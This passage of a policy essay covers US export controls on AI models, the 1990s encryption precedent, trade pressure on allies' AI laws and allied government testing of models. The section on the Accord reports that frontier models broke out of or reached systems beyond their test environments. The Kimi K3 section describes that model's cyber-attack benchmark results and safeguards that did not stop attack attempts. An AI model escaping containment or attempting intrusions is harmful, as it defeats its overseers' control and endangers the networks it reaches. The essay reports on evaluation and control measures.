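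Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether access to the running model amounts to a "release" of technology, which a deemed export requires. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A customer who queries the model sees neither its weights nor its source code.

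Commerce's best reply is that enough access could amount to a transfer of the model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that people can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States that runnable version as a deemed export. The comparison is good for a single user but less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of questions, because the result may be a working competitor.

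BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud services also weaken Commerce's legal position, as does the pending Remote Access Security Act. Mayer Brown, in an analysis reprinted by Mondaq, interprets the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS still lacks the power to control remote access. In November BIS could at least argue that it was regulating exported hardware. It could not argue that in June, because Anthropic's customers were using servers that had never left the United States.

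Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the sympathetic view that an official who fears a powerful model is unsafe can reasonably stop access first and settle the technical argument later, since export controls have long covered software and knowledge as well as goods. This is a good reason for Congress to create an emergency power, but it does not show that Congress has already done so.

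No court has decided the question. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026), arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Anthropic never sued. Even a weak legal theory can be effective when the company facing it would lose more by fighting for months than by making promises within two weeks.

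Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a temporary entry on the Commerce Control List with technical thresholds, so that every developer could see which models cause concern. The entry would treat competitors alike, but it would not settle whether remote use of a model is an export.

### The encryption precedent

The closest precedent is US encryption policy in the 1990s. The government restricted exports of a digital product in which American companies led, then tried to use export permission to change how companies built it.

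Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed strong encryption as a munition. Companies selling ordinary software abroad could usually get approval only for 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used spare computers to break one in eight days. Netscape sold Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners the 40-bit version.

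When Commerce took over the encryption controls, it let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let police with legal authority obtain a customer's key. Officials would review each company's progress every six months. As with Anthropic, permission to sell abroad depended on a promise about the product's design, and the government could withdraw that permission.

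The Clinton administration also appointed an envoy, David Aaron, to persuade allies to adopt the same approach. They mostly declined. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mainly rich democracies, refused to endorse key recovery in its 1997 guidelines, and Germany firmly backed strong encryption in 1999. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a product that American police could open, and they could get encryption elsewhere. The administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998 and removed most of the remaining restrictions in January 2000.

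AI safeguards may fare better with allies than key recovery did. Key recovery helped American police but worked against customers' interests, while a safeguard that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks protects hospitals in Lyon as well as in Chicago. Allies may object more to having no part in writing a rule requiring such safeguards than to its content.

Hoefer reads the court cases of the 1990s as settling that the government can control code as well as physical goods, but they did not settle how far that control can go. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the licensing rules violated free speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but Commerce relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In the Legion case, too, the government gave up the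 restriction before judges could make a final ruling on its power.

One of the encryption rules offers Commerce some support. It treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export if foreigners could download it, unless the operator checked that the receiving computers were in the United States or Canada. Commerce could argue that Anthropic made Fable 5 available to foreigners in the same way. But someone who downloaded encryption software kept a copy of it, while a Fable 5 customer receives only the model's answers. Commerce also issued the encryption rule publicly and limited it to encryption.

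The encryption export controls of the 1990s were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted the weak keys designed for exports. Attackers could use those keys to break into supposedly secure connections, including connections to American websites. Restricting a defensive tool can similarly leave allies and Americans exposed, especially when companies and governments depend on the same software.

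### Trusted partners at Evian

The order took effect three days before the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met at Evian in France. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed wider access to American models, mainly with Lutnick. The idea was to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use models that the United States restricted for others. The diplomats who described the talks to Reuters stressed stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. They did not mention model testing or any other duty that partners would accept in return.

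European leaders wanted access as a matter of principle. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes German Chancellor Friedrich Merz as saying the potential of the new technologies "should be available for all countries". Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the plan as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron predicted progress within weeks.

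The G7 leaders discussed the trusted-partner scheme, but their joint statement promised less. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that they pledged closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. The talks became less urgent when Commerce lifted the controls two weeks later, and by early December the G7 had not announced a scheme.

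This was a missed chance to test the bargain that supporters of conditional supply have proposed. The G7 governments badly wanted access that Washington could withhold, and most could have tested models or required incident reports at home. Washington might have offered dependable access to countries that did so. But such terms would have been difficult to write in a few weeks, when the United States had no binding standard of its own for allies to match.

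### Who gets new models first

On the day Commerce exempted the first Mythos 5 users, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models. The company had previewed them to the government and, at the government's request, offered them first to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release. The government had not publicly imposed a licence requirement on the company. DW also reported the government's request the day after Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic.

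At the congressional hearing in July, Kessler made the threat behind the voluntary arrangement in Trump's June order explicit, warning that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that stay outside it. Developers can still decline to give the government early access, but they must now consider that Anthropic cooperated before its launch and was shut down anyway.

Staged release can be a sensible safety measure because it gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool, and lets developers correct problems while few people are using a model. Its value to allies depends on who gets access first. If officials approve mainly American organisations, a German electricity company could spend weeks exposed to flaws that its American counterpart has already found and fixed.

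A future order could also treat foreigners more harshly while disrupting Americans less. During the shutdown Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect information on citizenship and nationality, according to an article on Mondaq. If the company can reliably identify foreign users, it can cut them off without disabling the model for Americans. In June American customers also lost access and had good reason to complain, but allied users might have to complain about a future order without them.

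Five Democratic senators warned on 3 August, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), that sudden restrictions could lead companies and governments to adopt Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI company had roughly doubled after the June order. That increase reflects investors' expectations and does not show that customers switched models. Some allied governments have since moved to develop AI of their own, though the order was not their only reason. The senators asked Commerce and other agencies to publish their standards for restricting a model and to explain how they would avoid disrupting allied users.

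By September the dispute between Anthropic and the administration had eased. Lutnick told Axios that the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". From these remarks, other developers and allied governments cannot easily tell whether good standing depends on safe models or on good relations with officials.

In late September the White House also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute. It said the developers were American and the United States should check their systems first, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites British and American press reports. Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed itself within about two weeks, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.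 *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) describes the change as a softer American stance on international safety work.

Britain had built one of the world's leading public institutes for testing models, and for a short time the US government asked companies not to use it. The request discouraged the kind of work that a policy of spreading safety standards would reward.

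*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers to take smaller steps than a worldwide shutdown. The agency would also work towards mutual recognition with allies, so that each country could accept the others' reviews. Under such a system, US officials might have given weight to British tests. In June, British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though the British institute had tested its safeguards before launch.

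## Trade pressure on allies' own AI laws

Export controls limit what an ally can buy from the United States, while tariffs and trade deals affect what it can sell there. Since 2025, American negotiators have used access to the US market to ask partners to copy US security rules for chips, and to press some of the same partners to loosen laws that bind American technology companies.

### Security rules in trade agreements

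In August 2025 the European Union and the United States published a framework for a trade deal under which the United States would charge a 15% tariff on most European goods, or its ordinary tariff where that was higher. Under the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, enough for about 1.6 million H100s at $25,000 each. It also plans to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States promised to "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once the requirements were in place.

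That promise was worth little to Europe, because most buyers there could already import the chips without a licence. The two sides also left the requirements undefined. They might involve guards and chip inventories at data centres, as in the Diffusion Rule, or stricter checks on re-exports, but neither would oblige a developer to test a model.

The framework is not legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund (2025) pointed out, and the Commission cannot order European companies to buy Nvidia processors.

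On 26 October 2025, Malaysia signed the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* with the United States. Article 5.2 of the text published by Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry commits the country to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also stop its companies from supplying what American companies may not, and cooperate in restricting dealings with firms on the BIS Entity List. In return, the United States "may" take this cooperation into account when it administers its own controls. Cambodia signed a similar agreement the same day that also requires it to align with American export controls.

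The Netherlands and Japan negotiated which machines they would control, whereas Malaysia accepted a list written by US officials, probably including any later additions. If BIS made a safety test a condition of exporting an AI model, Malaysia would arguably have to apply the same condition. Malaysia's commitment could therefore spread a safety rule, although it was written with China in mind.

Neither agreement carries much legal weight at present. Both governments must complete domestic procedures after signing, and Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists no implementation date for the American side of the Malaysian deal. If Malaysia signs a trade deal with another country that jeopardises essential American interests, Washington may end the agreement and restore the tariffs in a presidential order of April 2025. The Supreme Court weakened this penalty in February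 2026 by striking down emergency tariffs, including those in the order.

The Section 301 tariffs that the US Trade Representative proposed in November 2026 over excess factory capacity partly restore the threat, and could reach 18% for both Malaysia and Cambodia. According to the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026), officials also asked for comments on how far existing trade agreements already address the complaint. The two governments may therefore find it useful to point to their promises, even though these are not yet in force. However, signing did not stop BIS from introducing a licence requirement in the same month for advanced chips going to Malaysia.

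The Malaysian agreement would also restrict how the country regulates AI. Article 3.4 forbids Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. A regulator may still demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection. A law requiring every developer to deposit its model weights with a government laboratory before launch would probably breach the article, because weights are proprietary and a routine deposit is not a specific inspection. A law requiring tests through the model's ordinary online interface would be easier to defend. A footnote recognizes Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest, but it is attached to a different clause, on discrimination against American digital services.

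### AI testing in the technology deals

The United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain in September 2025, and with Japan and South Korea the following month. These non-binding agreements address AI testing directly, through CAISI and its counterparts abroad.

| Partner | Terms on AI testing | Terms on rules and controls | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Joint work on measurement and standards for models, study of the most advanced models' capabilities, staff exchanges | "Pro-innovation" AI policy; promotion of both countries' AI exports | Suspended by Washington in December 2025; talks partly resumed |
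| Japan | "Refocusing" of the two institutes' partnership on measurement, industry standards and understanding of models | Rigorous enforcement and strengthening of technology protections; harmonised guidelines where applicable | Operative since both sides signed on 28 October 2025 |
| South Korea | "Refocusing" of the partnership on measurement and standards | Stronger technology protection; fewer operational burdens on technology and platform companies | Working group agreed in February 2026 |

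The British terms come from the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* and the Japanese terms from the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025). For South Korea, the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) summarizes the terms, and Asia Business Daily (2026) reports on the working group.

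"Refocusing" suggests a change of purpose. In the Japanese text, the institutes' shared mission is to promote AI innovation by fostering a "secure and trustworthy" ecosystem, and they are to study advanced models "to drive continued AI adoption". No government agreed to require developers to test their models, or to block the release of a model that failed a test. The work could still matter for safety, since a regulator cannot sensibly require a test nobody knows how to run. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* also lists safety standards among the subjects of the Korean deal, alongside enforcement of controls on computing power.

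Unlike the Japanese deal, the British one was vulnerable because the two governments tied its start to "substantive progress" on their wider trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. The United States paused the technology deal in December 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) cites a New York Times report that American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food imports. One British official called the tax "a red herring" and described talks on several difficult issues, according to PYMNTS's *US Puts Tech Deal With UK on Hold*. None of the reported grievances concerned how Britain tests or regulates AI models.

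A dispute partly about food delayed a promise to study advanced models together. The practical damage was probably small, because the British institute kept testing American models without the deal. But a partner that wants dependable cooperation on testing has reason to prefer the Japanese version of the deal, which does not depend on any other negotiation.

Talks with Britain resumed in February 2026. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that by late October the two sides had still not agreed on the tax and the online safety rules, and that companies had abandoned some of the investments linked to the deal. The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes.

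The pressure seems to have had some effect. In December 2025 British ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital rules and taxes. In August 2026 the government of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signalled that it might reconsider the digital services tax. Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that this followed an American warning that the tariff threat was "not a bluff". Politico's more cautious account, which Kirkwood cites, was that Britain would replace the tax once governments agreed a global one. Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats had also told Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

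### The European laws under threat

The EU regulates technology companies under several laws that American critics often discuss together. The Digital Markets Act sets competition rules for the largest platforms. The Digital Services Act governs how platforms handle illegal content and how openly they operate. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Several member states also tax digital services.

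Section 301 is a flexible tool against such laws because the United States can retaliate against industries that are not part of the dispute. According to TechInformed, it can impose fees or restrictions on a country's services as well as its goods. The United States could, for example, respond to a European decision about a search engine with tariffs on European cars.

| Date | American step | Complaint | Stage by early December 2026 |
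|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trade Representative threatens fees or restrictions on European service companies | "Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives" aimed at American companies | Threat |
| June 2026 | Trump threatens a 100% tariff on French wine | France's digital services tax | Threat |
| Mid-2026 | Trade Representative opens a case against Germany | Drug prices | Case opened |
| July 2026 | Trump announces a case against the EU | Fines on Google, Apple and other American companies | No sign of a formal opening by late November |
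| November 2026 | Trade Representative proposes 15% tariffs on EU goods | Excess factory capacity | Hearings start on 25 January 2027 |

The December 2025 threat came days after the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly over its paid blue checkmark. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that American officials listed companies that they said enjoyed free access to the US market. The list included DHL, SAP and Mistral AI, a French developer of large AI models, which could therefore face retaliation over a dispute about social media.

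The July announcement followed an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. Trump wrote that the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe and predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Members of Congress had asked for a trade investigation of both platform laws three days earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Four months after the announcement, a Townhall opinion column was still urging the president to open the investigation formally (*Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans*, 2026).

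The opened cases in the table concern factory capacity and German drug prices. The US Trade Representative's office (USTR) scheduled a September hearing on the drug prices. None of the threats in the table mentions the AI Act. The word "directives" in the December statement might be broad enough to include it, but USTR was reacting to a fine on a social network. USTR did open a digital case elsewhere in July 2025, on Brazil's rules for digital trade and electronic payments, according to Daily Torch (2026), an advocacy site.

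The US has raised diplomatic objections to the EU's AI Act. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission in Brussels had written to the European Commission and several governments to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, which requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks.

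The Commission published the code in July 2025 despite the American objection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. The objection is the clearest example of the US government opposing Europe's safety rules for frontier models, and it failed to stop the code. But it was made in a letter with no tariff attached, so it is weak evidence of how the EU would respond to a direct trade threat over the same rules.

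### Why the EU delayed parts of the AI Act

The AI Act takes effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began in February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The largest set of rules covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

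In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on fixed dates. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to those inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned.

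The timing gives some support to the view that Washington caused the proposed delay. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in July 2025, the trade framework came in August, and the Commission proposed the delay in November. That month, the Financial Times reported a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration over changes to the AI Act and other digital laws. Five days after the proposal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in Brussels that Europe could get lower steel and aluminium tariffs if it changed its digital rules. His remark can't have caused a proposal already published, but he may have been repeating in public what officials had heard in private.

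The domestic causes are stronger. Companies normally show compliance with EU product rules by following technical standards, but the European bodies writing the AI standards missed their April 2025 deadline by a wide margin. Many member states had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. A hospital or bank would have had to follow detailed rules without an agreed way to show compliance.

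European politicians and companies also asked for a delay to the AI Act. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for one in June 2025. The following month, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, said the next stage of high-risk rules should wait until officials better understood the drawbacks. By then the Commission was simplifying laws in many fields, including corporate sustainability reporting.

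The EU's choice of which rules to delay is better evidence of its motives than the dates are. American companies build most of the frontier models, so an EU trying mainly to please Washington would have postponed the duties on general-purpose models. It left those on schedule, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began in August 2026. The postponed rules fall heavily on European banks, hospitals, employers and machine makers, so the delay matches the demands of European industry better than those of the US mission. It also benefits American suppliers of high-risk software, so American influence can't be ruled out. American pressure may have made it easier for the Commission to change its mind, but the missing standards alone would probably have forced some delay.

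Enforcement may be a better place to look for American influence. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* summarises a September 2026 Financial Times report that tariff threats had affected the Commission's handling of American technology companies for 18 months and divided its officials. One official told the newspaper that Brussels avoids unnecessary provocations on technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure stops it from opening investigations. The report concerns platforms, but the Commission also has discretion over when to investigate a model developer and how much to fine it. Such restraint is much harder for outsiders to detect than a change in the law.

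### South Korea's AI law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires risk management by developers of very large models, labels on AI-generated content, and a representative in the country for large foreign providers. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

Daily Torch wrote that month that American officials had repeatedly warned Seoul of a Section 301 case if it pursued legislation harmful to American technology companies. The site supports such cases and doesn't tie the warnings to the AI law. In trade terms the two governments published in November 2025, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital laws, such as those on network usage fees and online platforms. In the technology deal, Washington sought fewer burdens on platforms and the removal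 of barriers to new ways of hosting data.

There is little evidence of US pressure on South Korea's AI law itself. The grace period on fines has an obvious domestic explanation, since Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready. The US Trade Representative could easily target the requirement to appoint a local representative, which applies only to foreign companies. But the maximum fine is $20,000, which gives American developers little reason to lobby for a trade war.

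### The American complaint and the European reply

The American complaint is strongest on platforms. Five of the seven companies that the Commission regulates as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act are American. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the penalties on Google alone exceeded 2% of the EU's budget, as quoted by 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*. Townhall quotes France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, describing one expected Google fine of about $5 billion as "a new revenue stream". If ministers count on the money, American suspicions about the motive are understandable. ITIF, a Washington think tank, says in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) that years of friendlier talks achieved little, and treats a Section 301 case as the next step if the current talks fail.

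Critics also say the rules delay useful products. Apple withheld its AI features from European iPhones for several months in 2024 and 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act. Meta declined to release some of its models in Europe in 2024 because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. These decisions disadvantaged European users, but they arose from competition and privacy law, and major American developers have continued to sell their frontier models in Europe under the AI Act.

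The Commission replies that its laws apply to every company selling in Europe. It said Google had favoured its own shopping and travel services in search results and restricted app developers from pointing users to cheaper offers elsewhere. The €890 million fine was a small fraction of the legal maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover. In August 2026, Commission spokeswoman Arianna Podestà said the EU's regulatory autonomy was not open to negotiation, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. She was answering the American ambassador, Andrew Puzder, who wanted changes to laws on corporate sustainability.

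The European Commission had already bargained with the United States over some EU regulation. In the 2025 joint statement, it promised to reduce the burden of the sustainability rules and to propose changes to their liability provisions. It also confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make companies such as Netflix pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. The two sides agreed to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", but each can decide which barriers are unjustified. The statement does not mention the AI Act, and so far the EU has kept to its "not negotiable" position more closely on that law than on regulation in general.

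Safety rules for frontier models are vulnerable to American trade complaints even when they treat every company alike. Section 301 allows the United States to act against foreign policies that unreasonably burden American commerce, and most of the cost of any serious testing law falls on American companies because they make most frontier models. A European rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations may be neutral and still look like a tax on Americans, judging by the list of companies it affects.

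Each side could reduce that burden by accepting the other's tests. In the joint statement, the EU and the United States committed to negotiate such an arrangement for cybersecurity, but not for AI models. European officials would also need American tests worth accepting, and American AI testing is still voluntary.

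## Government testing of AI models and shared methods

The Commerce Department's AI testers work in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and has no power to block a sale. A separate Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issues export licences. If the US government wanted to make AI safety a condition of export, NIST's testers would probably have to work out what counts as safe.

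### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). In its May 2024 strategy, summarised in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the institute admitted that there were no standard ways to measure frontier models and that testing methods were immature. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that year to let the institute test their models.

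In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had issued only voluntary guidance. The new mandate appears in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

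| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | CAISI, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support coordination | Test commercial AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards |
| Risks studied | National security risks, and harms such as fraud and sexual abuse imagery made with AI | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; hidden flaws in rivals' systems |
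| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Work abroad | Build and chair a network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and secure US dominance of AI standards |

The last row matters most to allies. An ally that wanted to copy American testing practice would now deal with CAISI, which also has orders to argue against strict foreign rules. CAISI can still share methods, and a well-designed test is useful whoever designed it. But if CAISI advised that a test was unnecessary, a European regulator would have reason to wonder whether the advice was based on science or on those orders.

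Testing has expanded under the new name. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements to let CAISI examine their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

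CAISI's position in government is less secure. Congress has never written it into law, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his past work at Anthropic. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) circulated a draft bill that would give the office a legal basis and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

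The June 2026 order on early access to models also gave the lead to agencies other than Commerce. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the homeland security department's cyber agency were to design the early-access framework and a classified test of cyber abilities, and they only had to consult Commerce, through NIST. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework also stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

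### The network of institutes

In November 2024, the United States brought its partners' testers together in San Francisco for a meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) commits them to cooperate on research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of other countries, but does not require them to test any model or act on a result.

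Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see whether they would get the same scores. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores differed. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, although both had given the model the same eight worked examples. When the teams compared their code, they found differences in the maximum answer length and in how the software read the answers. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

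Debugging could not fix the second difference. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The scores, which combine how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds, were 82.7 for the United States, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. None of the scores was a mistake, because each team had measured the model under different conditions. But if a regulator had set the pass mark at 80, the model would have passed the American team's test and failed the other two.

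At a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on measurement. CAISI hosted the meeting and remained active, but in February 2026 NIST (2026) wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

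The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first shared guide. It covers tests that software can score and advises outside evaluators on choosing a test, drawing out a model's full abilities and recording what they did. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) draws heavily on an American draft from NIST, so American methods are already spreading to allies without trade pressure.

However, the guide leaves out most of what a licensing official would need, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, and how to interpret results. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's methods could enter binding law sooner in the EU than in the US, since the EU's code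 of practice already expects developers of the largest models to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities, the most useful recent example of allied testing.

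They used two main tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence. This would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

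Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, at 24%. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best two closed models had completed it six and seven times.

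NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) sets out several reasons for caution:

- Because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only some of their tests, and its overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone.
- They switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, so the comparison shows what those models can do and not what an ordinary customer could get from them.
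- The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route through it.

Ten attempts is also a small sample, and one success is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The gap in the average number of steps is stronger evidence that Kimi K3 was behind.

The finding most relevant to safety was that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude that automated attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer confined to a few closed models. An American export licence could not restrict Kimi K3, because its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese and anyone could download the weights once Moonshot published them. The two governments set no pass mark and attached no consequences to the scores.

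### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed tests in which their models broke into, or reached, systems outside the test environment. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

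1. Technical controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

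The Accord is a voluntary safety standard, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor or test method. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the event without signing, according to Hindustan Times.

Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Until they settle on common standards, an auditor can check only whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a developer with modest controls could get a good report.

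No foreign government signed the Accord, and it has no procedure for one to join. Mascellino, Business Standard and Hindustan Times do not mention any ally adopting or recognising it in their accounts of the signing. Allies may still benefit, because American developers mostly sell the same models abroad as at home. The EU would have little reason to adopt the Accord, though, since it already has binding obligations for the largest models.

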